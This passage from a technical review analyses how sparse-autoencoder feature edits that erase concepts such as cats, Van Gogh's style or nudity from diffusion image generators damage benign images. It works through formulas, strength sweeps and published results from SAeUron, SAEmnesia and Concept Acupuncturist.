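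The same formula holds for patches that contain the target, with their own $p$ and $m$. If the feature fires on 40% of those patches with a mean square of 25, the expected squared change there is $10\,(s-1)^2$, which is 125 times the change on benign patches. Changing the strength scales both changes by the same factor, so only a different feature, or a rule about where the edit applies, can improve this ratio. However, visible damage may not grow in proportion to squared distance, so the ratio does not determine which strength is best.

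An average also doesn't show how the damage is spread across pictures. On a grid of 16 by 16 patches, an average of 2% could mean about five affected patches in every benign picture, or about 100 in one picture out of twenty. At $s = -5$, an affected patch typically moves a distance of 12 in both cases. Damage to five patches might go unnoticed, but damage to 100 could ruin the picture. The concentrated pattern seems more likely for object features, which tend to fire on connected regions.

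Cywiński and Deja restrict their edit to patches on which the feature is more active than average, but this rule may protect benign images less than it seems. The average covers all patches in a validation set, including the many on which the feature is zero. In the example above, suppose that one validation image in twenty contains the target and that the feature's value is about 5 where it fires on the target and about 2 where it fires elsewhere. The average is then about 0.14. Almost every benign activation of about 2 exceeds that threshold, so the edit still applies to those patches. The rule mainly excludes weak activations, which contribute little to the expected change anyway.

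Other methods add a fixed vector to every patch. If the vector has length $a$, the squared length of the change is $a^2$ on every patch, whether or not the image contains anything related to the target.

### Overlapping directions and unfamiliar activations

In the earlier example with a horse direction of $(1, 0)$ and a grass direction of $(0.6, 0.8)$, the activation was $(6.2, 3.9)$. Suppose that a later layer responds to the activation's component along the grass direction. Before the edit this component is $6.2 \times 0.6 + 3.9 \times 0.8 = 6.84$. Ablating the horse feature lowers it to 5.04, and scaling that feature to −3 lowers it to −0.36. To the later layer the grass has vanished, although the edit left the grass feature's own value alone. In general, scaling feature 1 changes the component along direction 2 by

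$$(s-1)\,z_1\,(d_1 \cdot d_2).$$

The change is zero if $z_1$ is zero, so when an edit multiplies features, overlap alone cannot damage a sandwich picture in which the horse feature never fires. Where the feature does fire, overlap determines what else the edit damages. But overlap can also make the feature fire more often. A strongly active feature with a similar direction pushes the activation partly along the horse direction, and the encoder may then activate the horse feature weakly.

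If an edit scales several features by the same $s$, the expected squared change becomes

$$(s-1)^2 \Big[ \sum_i p_i m_i + 2\sum_{i<j} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, \mathbb{E}[z_i z_j] \Big].$$

The second sum counts only patches on which both features of a pair fire, because otherwise $z_i z_j$ is zero. Take two features that each fire on 2% of benign patches, always with activation 2:

| How the two features relate | Change at $s = 0$ | Change at $s = -5$ |
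|---|---|---|
| They never fire on the same patch | 0.16 | 5.76 |
| They fire together, at right angles | 0.16 | 5.76 |
| They fire together, with $d_1 \cdot d_2 = 0.5$ | 0.24 | 8.64 |
| They fire together, in the same direction | 0.32 | 11.52 |

The gap widens with more features. Ten such features firing together cause 10 times the squared change of one if their directions are at right angles, and 100 times if the directions coincide. Features chosen for a single concept are more likely than random ones to fire together and point in similar directions, so adding up their separate squared changes will often underestimate the damage.

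In *Disentangled Sparse Representations*, Kim and colleagues measured the overlap between pairs of UnlearnCanvas objects by counting the selected features they shared and computing the highest cosine similarity between the decoder directions of one object's features and those of the other. Both measures were higher for an ordinary SAE than for one they had trained to keep concepts apart. In the ordinary SAE, the average feature patterns of different objects had a similarity score of 0.73, so much of what it records about one object also appears in its record of others.

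Squared distance doesn't measure how later layers respond. Training fits those layers to the activations that ordinary pictures produce, so they may not respond sensibly to others. Cassano and colleagues, in their study of patch replacement, found that strong negative multipliers push many activations outside their normal range. Attention layers also pass information between patches, so disturbing a few patches can change the rest of the picture.

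### How often do the chosen features fire on benign images?

Applying the formula to a real edit requires $p$ and $m$ for the suppressed features, but direct measurements of these are scarce. Researchers usually report how they selected their features and how many images survived the edit, but not how often the features fired on benign images.

The score that Cywiński and Deja use to select features, which later studies have adopted, does not supply the missing numbers. It takes a feature's share of all feature activation on images of the target and subtracts its share on other images:

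$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{target}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{target}}} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{benign}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{benign}}},$$

where $\mu_i$ is feature $i$'s average activation. Shares of 5% and 1% give a score of 0.04, and so do shares of 4% and zero, but only the first feature ever fires on benign images. An average also mixes how often a feature fires with how strongly, while the expected damage depends on the square of its strength.

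*SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) scores how closely autoencoder features are tied to flowers. The best feature in SAeUron's autoencoder scores 0.0166, and the best one after SAEmnesia's training scores 0.0404. The scores don't show whether the second feature fires less on benign images or only more strongly on flowers.

The most useful evidence is indirect and comes from patch replacement, which overwrites the patches where the chosen features fire and, optionally, a margin around them. Adding a margin lowered accuracy on other objects (IRA) with SAeUron's features, as shown earlier. With SAEmnesia's features, Cassano and colleagues report an IRA of 95.73% without a margin, 91.92% with a margin of one patch and 85.16% with two. The features must therefore fire on some pictures of other objects, because otherwise the method would overwrite nothing in those pictures and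 the margin would have no effect.

So both sets of features fire on benign images, but these figures don't measure how often, because the margin turns one false detection into a block of overwritten patches. Some false detections may occur early in denoising, when the picture is still mostly noise. Even on images that contain the target, the detected patches are scattered at that stage and gather around the object later.

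With little compute, a researcher could run the unedited model on benign prompts, encode the activations, and record how often each selected feature is active at each step, along with its mean square activation. Publishing these measurements for close neighbours of the suppressed concept and for unrelated objects would let readers estimate the damage before anyone edited an image.

### The dog and truck test

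An appendix to *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* describes a test of how much damage depends on the direction of a push and how much any push would cause. The test adds a concept to a model rather than suppressing one, so it is only indirect evidence about suppression.

Shi and colleagues used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which ESD had erased cats. To build a cat direction, they ran the original model on pairs of prompts that differed only in naming a cat or a dog, and averaged the difference in feature activations. They kept the features that best distinguished the two animals and responded more weakly after the erasure. They then added eight times the average difference for these features to three blocks of the erased model, at every position and denoising step. As a control, they shuffled the same values onto other features and used the same multiplier.

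They applied both pushes to 40 prompts for dogs and 40 for trucks, all chosen because the original model drew the requested object. A recogniser then checked each picture for the object and for cats:

| Prompts | Model | Requested object present | Cat present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Original | 40 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Dogs | Cats erased | 32 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Dogs | Cats erased, random direction added | 35 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
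| Dogs | Cats erased, cat direction added | 20 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Trucks | Original | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Trucks | Cats erased | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Trucks | Cats erased, random direction added | 25 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Trucks | Cats erased, cat direction added | 22 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The two directions damaged trucks about equally. The random direction removed 15 trucks and the cat direction removed 18, a difference too small to mean much with 40 prompts. But on dog prompts, the cat direction removed 12 of the 32 dogs that had survived the erasure and put cats in 29 pictures, while the random direction caused no net loss of dogs and added almost no cats. Shi and colleagues conclude that general damage grows with the size of the push, while the appearance of cats depends on its direction and is strongest in related pictures.

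The second half of that conclusion has better support than the first. The test used only one strength, so its results do not establish how damage grows with the size of the push. Size also does not explain why a random push damaged 15 truck images but no dog images. Some images seem to tolerate a push better than others, and the test does not identify why. The two pushes also may not have moved the activation equally far, even though their feature values were matched.

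How Shi and colleagues built the direction partly explains the loss of dogs. The direction represents the difference between cats and dogs, so adding it can also subtract features that respond to dogs. A direction built by comparing cats with chairs might have reduced this loss.

Reversing the push to suppress cats, with an edit of the same size, probably would not draw cats, but it could still damage trucks in the way both tested directions did. This risk is greatest for methods that push every patch, as this test did. An edit that multiplied cat features would not change a truck image wherever those features were off.

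Only the two rows for the model with cats erased and nothing added show the effect of suppression itself. Erasing cats with ESD removed 8 of the 40 dogs and none of the trucks. ESD does not use SAE features, but it still damaged the category more similar to cats.

### Neighbours and broader categories

Concepts that resemble the target tend to be damaged most, because they share more of its features and directions. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) explains this for methods that remove a target direction from the vectors that cross-attention passes from the prompt to the image. The direction for a cartoon character also contains shapes and textures common to other characters. An artist's direction contains colours and brushstrokes that other painters use, and a celebrity's contains the general structure of a face.

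A small example shows the effect. Let the first number in a vector stand for Snoopy, the second for cartoon drawing in general and the third for Mickey Mouse. Snoopy's direction is $t = (1, 1, 0)$ and Mickey's vector is $v = (0, 1, 1)$. Removing the component of $v$ along $t$ gives

$$v - \frac{t \cdot v}{t \cdot t}\,t = (0, 1, 1) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1, 0) = (-0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1).$$

Mickey keeps everything that is specific to him but loses half of his cartoon component and acquires a negative amount of Snoopy.

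Upman and colleagues list the FID of several retained concepts after different methods have erased Snoopy. Concept Ablation fine-tunes the model, MACE combines changes to attention with small trained additions, SPM trains small adapters, and AdaVD removes the target direction as in the example:

| Method | Mickey | SpongeBob | Pikachu | Dog | Legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 38.44 | 41.59 | 29.68 | 27.76 | 27.36 |
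| MACE | 118.01 | 111.90 | 81.99 | 43.27 | 65.97 |
| SPM | 33.06 | 34.70 | 23.89 | 19.61 | 18.26 |
| AdaVD | 5.72 | 8.56 | 5.79 | 2.32 | 6.07 |

With the first three methods, Mickey and SpongeBob changed most. Dogs changed much less, even though Snoopy is a dog, which suggests that a shared drawing style mattered more than a shared species. A researcher who chose neighbours by meaning alone would have missed the largest changes.

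The pattern has exceptions. AdaVD changed images of the legislator slightly more than images of Mickey. Negative prompting, which steers generation away from a named concept, changed images of dogs (FID 67.51) more than images of Mickey (59.58). FIDs for different concepts are only roughly comparable, because some prompts produce more varied pictures than others.

For SAE edits, the clearest evidence comes from the UnlearnCanvas test in which the target is one object in one style. Kim and colleagues report these results for SAeUron and for a version of SAEmnesia that they adapted to the task:

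| Measure | SAeUron | SAEmnesia |
|---|---|---|
| Target combination no longer recognised | 63.00% | 81.00% |
| Accuracy on other objects in the same style | 16.98% | 59.58% |
| Accuracy on the same object in other styles | 75.84% | 11.18% |
| Accuracy on unrelated prompts | 71.90% | 54.60% |

SAeUron left more than a third of the target images recognisable and still ruined most other objects in the target's style. SAEmnesia preserved more of the style but lost the object almost everywhere. In both cases the edit spread from a narrow target to a broader category that contains it, probably because the selected features represented cartoon style or dogs, rather than cartoon dogs specifically. These figures come from a competing method's paper, and SAEmnesia was not designed for this task.

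Even when each concept has its own feature, similar objects still interfere with one another, as Cassano and colleagues acknowledge in *SAEmnesia*. They cite dogs and cats as a known difficulty for SAE methods. Their training penalises object features that fire together with style features, but not object features that fire together with each other. They consider some interference between similar objects inherent in any method that removes concepts. EMMA's results suggest that similar concepts also interfere with one another in most of the other methods it covers.

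### Nudity and people

Nudity is a difficult target because almost everything in a nude picture, including skin, faces and bodies, also appears in harmless portraits, sports photographs and beach scenes. A feature selected by comparing nudes with landscapes might represent people in general, so the benign images in the comparison need to include clothed people.

This problem also affects the measurements. Researchers often count exposed body parts with a detector that includes armpits and bellies. Without any edit, Cassano and colleagues detected 743 exposed parts in 4,703 images, and 43% of them were armpits or bellies. After patch replacement guided by a SAEmnesia feature, 27 parts remained, and 18 of those were armpits or bellies. Cassano and colleagues say these parts persisted because they often appear in pictures without nudity. With SAeUron's features, however, 21 parts remained, and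 9 of those were armpits or bellies, about the same share as before the edit.

A stronger edit can remove the person along with the nudity. Concept Acupuncturist, Xiahou and colleagues' method, trains one cross-attention block to match the output of an SAE edit. For nudity, the edit multiplies the most relevant feature by −8. On prompts from a standard nudity test set, the resulting model sometimes leaves out the person. On adversarial prompts, which are designed to get around the suppression, it more often generates a clothed person.

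Xiahou and colleagues attribute the missing people partly to the strength of the edit, but mainly to the lack of a replacement for what it suppresses. Some other methods steer nudity towards a chosen alternative such as "clothed". Theirs only suppresses the nudity features, so the model may produce images without nudity by leaving people out. The choice of block may also contribute, because they found the main nudity feature in the block that mainly governs composition, and a disturbance there could plausibly affect whether a person appears.

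In response to the charge of excessive forgetting, Xiahou and colleagues say that people still appear under other prompts and that milder suppression reduces the problem. This is a good answer to the worry that the model can no longer draw people. It does not help a user whose prompt calls for a person and who gets an empty room, and they do not say how often that happens.

Xiahou and colleagues' FIDs suggest that benign pictures change more when the target is nudity than when it is an object. In one-step generation, their method has an FID of 36.04 for nudity and 20.01 for churches. UCE, ConceptPrune and SAeUron also have higher FIDs for nudity (31 to 35) than for churches (19 to 21). But the benign prompts differ between the two targets. For nudity, Xiahou and colleagues pair each prompt with a version that lacks the nudity, while for churches they use prompts that may name other objects.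 The FIDs for nudity may therefore be higher because the benign pictures are more similar to the target, as many of them presumably show clothed people.

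## What happens as the suppression is made stronger?

A stronger edit moves activations further along the chosen features. In the experiments published so far, suppression rises steeply at first and then levels off, while damage to benign images keeps growing. The most detailed measurements come from Cywiński and Deja's SAeUron, which multiplies features in Stable Diffusion by negative numbers.

### How SAeUron sets the strength

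At every denoising step, SAeUron encodes each patch and changes the chosen features by the rule

$$z_i' = \begin{cases}\gamma\,\mu_i\,z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i,\\ z_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature's current activation, $\mu_i$ is its average activation on images of the target, and $\theta_i$ is its average over the whole validation set. The multiplier $\gamma$ is a negative number that the researcher picks for each concept. The rule is the same as scaling the feature by $s = \gamma\mu_i$, so the feature moves by $(1 + |\gamma|\mu_i)\,z_i$. For a feature with an average of 2 and a current activation of 3, this gives:

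| $\gamma$ | New value | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ablation) | 0 | 3 |
| −1 | −6 | 9 |
| −5 | −30 | 33 |
| −30 | −180 | 183 |

Multiplying by a feature's average activation widens the differences between features, although Cywiński and Deja describe the multiplier as normalised by that average. With $\gamma = -5$ and an activation of 3, a feature that averages 0.2 changes by 6 and one that averages 4 changes by 63. Cywiński and Deja also compute the averages separately for each denoising step, so the strength can change while a single image is being generated.

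The average includes patches where the feature is inactive, so the effect of a given $\gamma$ depends on how much of the picture the feature covers. Suppose a style feature and an object feature both reach 5 where they are active, but the style fills the picture and the object covers a tenth of it. Their averages are 5 and 0.5, so $\gamma = -1$ is as strong on the style feature as $\gamma = -10$ is on the object feature. Cywiński and Deja use −1 for all styles and multipliers much larger in magnitude for objects, and part of that difference may come from this averaging.

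Large multipliers also magnify faint activations. With an average of 2 and $\gamma = -30$, a patch where the feature's activation is only 0.15 moves by 9.15, if 0.15 is above the threshold. That is about three times as far as ablation moves a patch with an activation of 3. On a benign image, an activation this faint may be unrelated to the target.

### Does the edit keep the reconstruction error?

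Cywiński and Deja state that the edit includes the reconstruction error, while Cassano and colleagues write it without the error. Cywiński and Deja's published pseudocode does not resolve the question, because it cannot work as printed. Its last step adds the difference between the original and edited feature values, a list of 20,480 numbers, to an activation of 1,280 numbers. They presumably meant the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$. According to the documentation of eval-learn, a separate implementation of their method, the software adds a correction after reconstruction.

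Dropping the error could harm benign images at any strength, and Cassano and colleagues' scores for SAeUron do differ from the published ones:

| Source of the scores | UA | IRA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published version of SAeUron | 78.82% | 95.47% | 95.58% |
| Cassano and colleagues | 87.16% | 85.57% | 74.14% |

A missing error term could explain the lower retention, but so could stronger multipliers, which would also explain the higher UA.

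The implementations may also differ in strength because they edit different runs of the denoiser. Stable Diffusion normally runs its denoiser twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and combines the outputs as $u + w(c - u)$, where $c$ is the output with the prompt, $u$ is the output without it, and $w$ is often about 7.5. An edit that changes $c$ by $\delta$ changes the result by $w\delta$ if $u$ stays the same, but by only $\delta$ if $u$ also changes by $\delta$. The eval-learn software edits only the run with the prompt, whereas Cywiński and Deja apply their autoencoders to both. The same $\gamma$ could therefore act several times as strongly in eval-learn as in Cywiński and Deja's implementation.

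### Why zeroing is not enough

Cywiński and Deja tested multipliers from 0 to −30 on cats, dogs and towers, using between 1 and 30 features, and averaged the results over the three objects. At $\gamma = 0$, which is ablation on patches above the threshold, UA was between 1.3% and 8.7%. Even with 30 features zeroed, the classifier recognised the object in more than nine images out of ten.

Some of the concept may lie in other features or in the reconstruction error, and other parts of the network can also generate the object. When Cywiński and Deja bypassed the block they edit for objects, the objects were badly degraded but still visible. Bypassing the block they edit for styles removed the style almost completely, which fits the finding that a multiplier of −1 on a single feature is enough to suppress a style. The comparison is loose because bypassing a block removes only what that block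 adds, while SAeUron edits the whole activation that leaves it, including what earlier blocks contributed.

Negative scaling can cancel some of the remaining horse information, but only crudely, because the change it makes is proportional to the chosen feature's activation and the remaining information may not be. With $s = -2$, a patch with an activation of 1 goes to −2 and one with an activation of 5 goes to −10, even if both have the same amount of horse information left. A multiplier strong enough for the first patch may be far too strong for the second.

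There is also no reason to expect a large negative value to mean "no horse". SAE features are normally zero or positive, so training never establishes what a horse value of −30 should look like. Cassano and colleagues cite work that found a similar problem in language models, where useful interventions needed negative feature values that sparse autoencoders cannot represent.

### The shape of the curve

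The tests on cats, dogs and towers are the closest thing to a full strength curve for SAeUron. These are the results for 5 and 20 features, in per cent:

| $\gamma$ | UA, 5 features | IRA, 5 features | CRA, 5 features | UA, 20 features | IRA, 20 features | CRA, 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 8.7 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| −5 | 68.3 | 98.3 | 97.9 | 73.7 | 98.0 | 97.9 |
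| −10 | 69.7 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 94.3 | 95.0 | 96.4 |
| −15 | 72.7 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 95.7 | 93.8 | 94.9 |
| −20 | 71.7 | 93.9 | 93.8 | 95.7 | 93.5 | 93.7 |
| −25 | 74.7 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 76.3 | 93.2 | 92.2 |
| −30 | 73.0 | 94.3 | 92.0 | 76.0 | 93.0 | 91.4 |

With five features, a strength of −5 produces almost all the suppression. Increasing the strength to −30 raises UA by about 5 more points but lowers IRA by 4 points and CRA by 6. With 20 features, UA levels off between −10 and −20. Beyond −20, UA falls by almost 20 points, CRA continues to decline, and IRA also falls.

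CRA falls almost linearly, by a little over one point for each increase of 5 in $|\gamma|$. The distance a feature moves also grows linearly with $|\gamma|$, but the squared distance used earlier to estimate damage grows much faster, by up to 36 times between −5 and −30. A classifier's accuracy is evidently less sensitive than that estimate, perhaps because the classifier can still classify the style of a fairly damaged picture correctly.

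The drop in UA at high strength is odd, since a stronger edit should not bring the object back. The classifier may be labeling the ruined pictures as one of the three objects, much as it labeled ESD's leftover textures as the sea. Cywiński and Deja describe the method as robust over a broad range of settings and do not discuss the drop.

Averaging over three objects may also create a plateau that no single object has, since each object might have its own sharp threshold. The average UA would be about 70% if two objects had almost disappeared and the third was almost untouched. The third is probably the tower, because towers had a UA of only 50% in the final test, compared with over 99% for cats and dogs.

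The grid has no values between 0 and −5, where UA rises by more than 60 points. If −2 removed most of the target, it would probably do less damage than any of the stronger settings tested. The grid results also differ from the final test. One feature at −15 gave an average UA of 22.0% in the grid, so UA for cats can have been at most 66%, but in the final test the same setting removed cats from 99.4% of images. The two used different prompts, and the size of the gap suggests that a strength tuned on one set of prompts may not carry over to another.

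### Tuned strengths for different objects

For the final test, Cywiński and Deja chose a multiplier and a number of features for each object. The published multipliers run from −5 for frogs to −30 for six objects. The last column below gives the lowest accuracy among the 19 objects that should have survived:

| Object removed | Features | $\gamma$ | UA | Lowest accuracy on another object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
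| Frogs | 5 | −5 | 100.0% | 48.8% (fishes) |
| Cats | 1 | −15 | 99.4% | 0.0% (dogs) |
| Butterflies | 3 | −15 | 46.6% | 91.6% (statues) |
| Humans | 25 | −20 | 8.6% | 88.6% (statues) |
| Trees | 30 | −25 | 32.8% | 93.4% (birds) |
| Statues | 20 | −30 | 27.0% | 93.4% (towers) |
| Fishes | 2 | −30 | 97.4% | 4.6% (rabbits) |
| Waterfalls | 30 | −30 | 94.4% | 84.0% (birds) |

The multiplier is a poor predictor of how strongly an edit acts. At −5, frogs disappear completely, and so do about half of the fishes. At −20, with five times as many features, humans remain recognisable in more than 90% of images and other objects are barely affected. This may be because the human features have low averages, which would make the actual change small, or because other parts of the network restore the human afterwards.

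Where the edit does work, it can severely damage a few other classes. Suppressing a single cat feature at −15 left no dogs and only 3% of rabbits recognisable, though IRA was still about 87%.

The multipliers also changed between versions of the paper. The preprint used −1 for flames, jellyfish, towers and waterfalls and −30 for cats, frogs, fishes and architecture. The published version used −30 for waterfalls and −5 for frogs. The preprint selected about two features per object and the published version about 15, so a multiplier tuned for one set of features does not transfer to another, even for the same object.

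Stronger suppression is unlikely to help when the autoencoder has no suitable features. On a benchmark of prompts for hateful, violent and otherwise inappropriate images, SAeUron produced inappropriate content in 44.6% of cases, compared with 46.9% for the unedited model. Cywiński and Deja attribute this small difference to the autoencoder's features, which represent visible things such as a cat's ears or whiskers rather than abstract ideas such as harassment.

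### Activations outside the normal range

To explain the damage inside target images, Cassano and colleagues looked at the activations. They generated one image of each UnlearnCanvas object and recorded the patches on which the autoencoder detected the object. They then did the same with the edit switched on, using the smallest, median and largest multiplier for each of four methods.

SAeUron and SAEmnesia multiply the feature's value. The other two methods shift the activation by a fixed amount along a decoder direction wherever the feature fires. One of these is G-SAE, which uses labels during training to tie features to named concepts and which Cassano and colleagues adapted from language models. The other uses the autoencoder that Surkov and colleagues trained on SDXL-Turbo. The first two columns of figures are for the median multiplier, and the last two are for images edited at tuned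 strengths:

| Method | Activation values outside the original range | Activation lengths outside the original distribution | Artifact rate | UA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% | 87.16% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% | 94.65% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% | 78.14% |
| SDXL-Turbo SAE | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% | 13.92% |

Without any edit, the artifact rate was 2% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1% for SDXL-Turbo, each measured on 1,020 images. Most original activations had a length of around 100, but some edited ones reached 1,000, so later layers received much longer vectors than they normally process.

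Cassano and colleagues conclude that these unusual activations cause the artifacts. This is plausible, but neither measure of unusualness predicts the artifact rate well. Almost all of G-SAE's edited activations have an abnormal length, yet it has the lowest artifact rate of the four. The SDXL-Turbo autoencoder puts three times as many values out of range as SAeUron, but its artifact rate is only 4 points higher. Differences between the models and the edits could explain some of this mismatch, as could the use of median multipliers for one measurement and tuned ones for the other.

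Researchers could test this explanation more directly by shrinking each edited activation back to its original length while keeping its new direction. If the artifacts disappeared, excessive length would probably be the cause. If they remained, the new direction would be causing them, and a weaker or different edit would be needed.

The SDXL-Turbo result also shows that an edit can damage many images without suppressing the object much. The edit spoiled 61% of the images, but the classifier still recognised the object in 86% of them. That generator was not fine-tuned on UnlearnCanvas, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others, but the damage was clearly out of proportion to the suppression.

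### How artifact rates vary

SAeUron's artifact rate was 57% overall but varied widely by object. Cassano and colleagues found artifacts in 98.0% of images after removing birds, 88.2% after removing cats, 74.5% after removing bears, 56.9% after removing dogs and 31.4% after removing humans. These percentages correspond to 51 images per object, so small differences mean little, but the gap between birds and humans is far too large to be due to chance.

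The published multipliers do not explain this order. Birds have one of the mildest, at −10, and bears have one of the strongest, at −30. If Cassano and colleagues used these settings, a multiplier of −10 spoiled almost every bird image, whereas −30 spoiled three quarters of the bear images. The number of features and their average activations probably matter more.

The true rates may be even higher, because the model that estimated them missed more than half of the damage that human raters saw in SAEmnesia's images. The raters agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), and Cassano and colleagues therefore regard the model's figures as conservative. This comparison did not include SAeUron images, so it does not show how far the 57% should be corrected.

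An artifact rate at each strength is missing. Cassano and colleagues measured artifacts only at the multiplier tuned for each object, and illustrated the effect of other multipliers with pictures of horses. Since researchers tune for accuracy, which does not account for ruined target images, they may choose strengths well past the point where artifacts become common. Measuring the artifact rate at each multiplier in the SAeUron grid would show whether −5 gives most of the suppression with far fewer ruined images.

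### The strength sweep in Concept Acupuncturist

The strength is easier to interpret in the rule used by Xiahou and colleagues, because their scaling factor $a$ multiplies the activation directly, without the feature's average. For the most relevant feature, $a$ is therefore the same as $s$. Other selected features get a smaller factor in proportion to their relevance scores, and those with less than a fifth of the top score stay unchanged. This concentrates the suppression on the features most specific to the target. If three features score 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 and $a = -8$, their factors are −8, −4.8 and −1.6.

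They varied $a$ from −3 to −10 for each of their four targets. The forgetting rate generally rose with strength, and FID on benign prompts sometimes worsened. At −3, pictures in Van Gogh's style kept their characteristic star patterns. Factors near −10 noticeably reduced the quality of the images, so Xiahou and colleagues advise against going beyond that. These are the factors that they chose, with results for one-step generation on SDXL-Turbo:

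| Target | Chosen $a$ | Forgetting rate, unedited | Forgetting rate, edited | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | −8 | 7.44% | 94.16% | 36.04 |
| Van Gogh's style | −7 | 57.68% | 95.92% | 41.49 |
| Church | −9 | 1.60% | 84.40% | 20.01 |
| Parachute | −5 | 1.60% | 45.60% | 21.80 |

Van Gogh's style has the highest FID, and the edit sometimes changed the picture's main subject as well as its style. Xiahou and colleagues recommend a milder strength of −5 or −6 in practice, noting that the style affects the whole image and that the Van Gogh classifier does not always match human perception. Raising the strength until the classifier no longer detects the style can therefore mean suppressing more than is needed for a person to stop seeing it.

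Concept Acupuncturist trains the edit into the model's weights, and a second term in the training objective rewards leaving benign activations unchanged. The weight $\lambda$ on that term therefore also affects the final strength of the suppression. The formula implies that a larger $\lambda$ should protect benign images and weaken the forgetting, but Xiahou and colleagues report that small values led to too little forgetting and very large ones to excessive editing. They do not explain this discrepancy, which makes the effect of $a$ harder to separate from the effect of training.

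The sweep also covered a narrow range, used one image per prompt, and held $\lambda$ at the value that worked best for each target. It supports a general trend of more forgetting and some loss of quality as the strength rises, but it is too coarse to show where further suppression stops being worth the damage.

The suitable range also depends on the model and its autoencoder. For parachutes, Xiahou and colleagues used $a = -5$ on SDXL-Turbo and SDXL but −120 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where they used SAeUron's autoencoders. Their factors for the other three targets on that model ran from −15 to −20. The training images for SAeUron's object autoencoder showed the 20 UnlearnCanvas objects, which do not include parachutes. If that is the autoencoder they used, it may have no parachute feature, only features that respond weakly to parachutes and so need a very large multiplier to have any effect.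 At −120, the edit removed parachutes from 98% of the images, but its FID was 92.31, about 20 points higher than for churches on the same model.

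## What happens as more features, patches, layers or steps are edited?

A broader edit can suppress parts of a concept that a narrow edit misses, but it also risks altering more benign images. The trade-off depends on which features, patches, blocks and denoising steps the edit covers.

### Choosing the features

The importance score that Cywiński and Deja use in SAeUron, a feature's share of activation on target images minus its share on other images, can favour a shared feature over a specific one. Suppose the target is cats, and the average activations of all features add up to 30 on both sets of images:

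| Feature | Average on cats | Average elsewhere | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.0200 − 0.0003 = 0.0197 |
| Fur | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.0500 − 0.0300 = 0.0200 |

The whisker feature is 60 times as active on cats as elsewhere and the fur feature less than twice as active, yet fur ranks first, so an edit limited to one feature would suppress fur on every animal. Cywiński and Deja divide by the total activation to keep features active on many concepts from dominating, but the division treats all features in a set alike and cannot change the order here. Ranking by the ratio of activity on cats to activity elsewhere would put whiskers first, but it would also promote features so rare that suppressing them achieves nothing.

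A percentile threshold then sets how many features to edit. Of 20,480 scores, one lies above the 99.999th percentile, two above the 99.995th and three above the 99.99th. In the preprint, Cywiński and Deja used the strictest threshold for every style, which selects one feature per denoising step. They used it for eight of the 20 objects and each of the other two thresholds for six, an average of 1.9 features per step. The rule selects this many features whether or not the autoencoder has a good one for the concept. The highest scores also fall as denoising proceeds, so the features selected at later steps are less specific to the target.

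Many features besides the selected ones carry information about an object. Cywiński and Deja trained a simple classifier to name the object from the selected features alone, and it was accurate at most denoising steps. The classifier was less accurate with the same number of randomly chosen features, but still far better than guessing. Suppressing one or two features therefore leaves later layers with plenty of other information about the object.

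### One feature for nudity, several for a church

Xiahou and colleagues found that how many features must be suppressed to remove a concept depends on the concept. In SDXL-Turbo, suppressing a single feature, number 4913 in the block that governs composition, removed nudity. For churches, they suppressed the five most active features one at a time, and none fully removed the building. They suggest that a church consists of distinct parts, such as spires and walls, each with its own features, or that the autoencoder was trained on too few varied churches to form a concentrated feature.

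Concept Acupuncturist varies the number of features it edits by concept. With a cut-off at a fifth of the top score, it edits two features for nudity, two for Van Gogh's style, eight for churches and nine for parachutes. Editing more features does not guarantee suppression, since the nine-feature edit removed parachutes from fewer than half of the one-step images. It does not necessarily cause more damage either. The FID on benign prompts was 20 for churches, with eight features edited, and 36 for nudity, with two, although the prompts differed.

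Because the method scales lesser features down in proportion to their scores, adding features to the list changes the activation less than it would if every feature were scaled by the full factor. For example, eight equally active features at right angles to each other might have scores at 100, 80, 60, 50, 40, 30, 25 and 20% of the highest. Scaling them all by −9 would move the activation by a squared distance of 800, in units of one feature's squared activation. Scaling them in proportion, with −9 for the highest, would move it by 292. Features at the bottom of the list can still change substantially. A feature at 20% gets a factor of −1.8 and moves 2.8 times as far as ablation would move it, although a feature at 19% does not change.

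Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, instead reduce the strength by rank. They edit ten features in each block, with weights that fall from 1 for the first to 0.1 for the tenth. At the strength they use for nudity, the average $s$ is −4 for the first feature and 0.5 for the tenth, before they cap the change at each step. They also exclude features that are active more than 90% of the time, which removes the most general ones but would probably not exclude fur.

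When Lei and Yao repeated the feature selection with different random seeds, the lists had a Jaccard index (shared features divided by all features on either list) of 0.525. Two lists of ten with that overlap would share about seven features. The features that changed were presumably among the lower-ranked ones, so editing those as well may increase damage without reliably increasing suppression.

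### Earlier evidence from GANs

Researchers had studied broader edits years earlier in generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator that draws a picture in a single pass. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) switched off individual units, which are neurons rather than learned feature directions. They chose the units by measuring how switching them on and off affected an object in the image. In a GAN that drew the outsides of churches, the trees faded as they switched off more tree units, while the buildings remained. In a follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) switched off 20 units, which removed more than half of the tree pixels, and the GAN drew the parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden.

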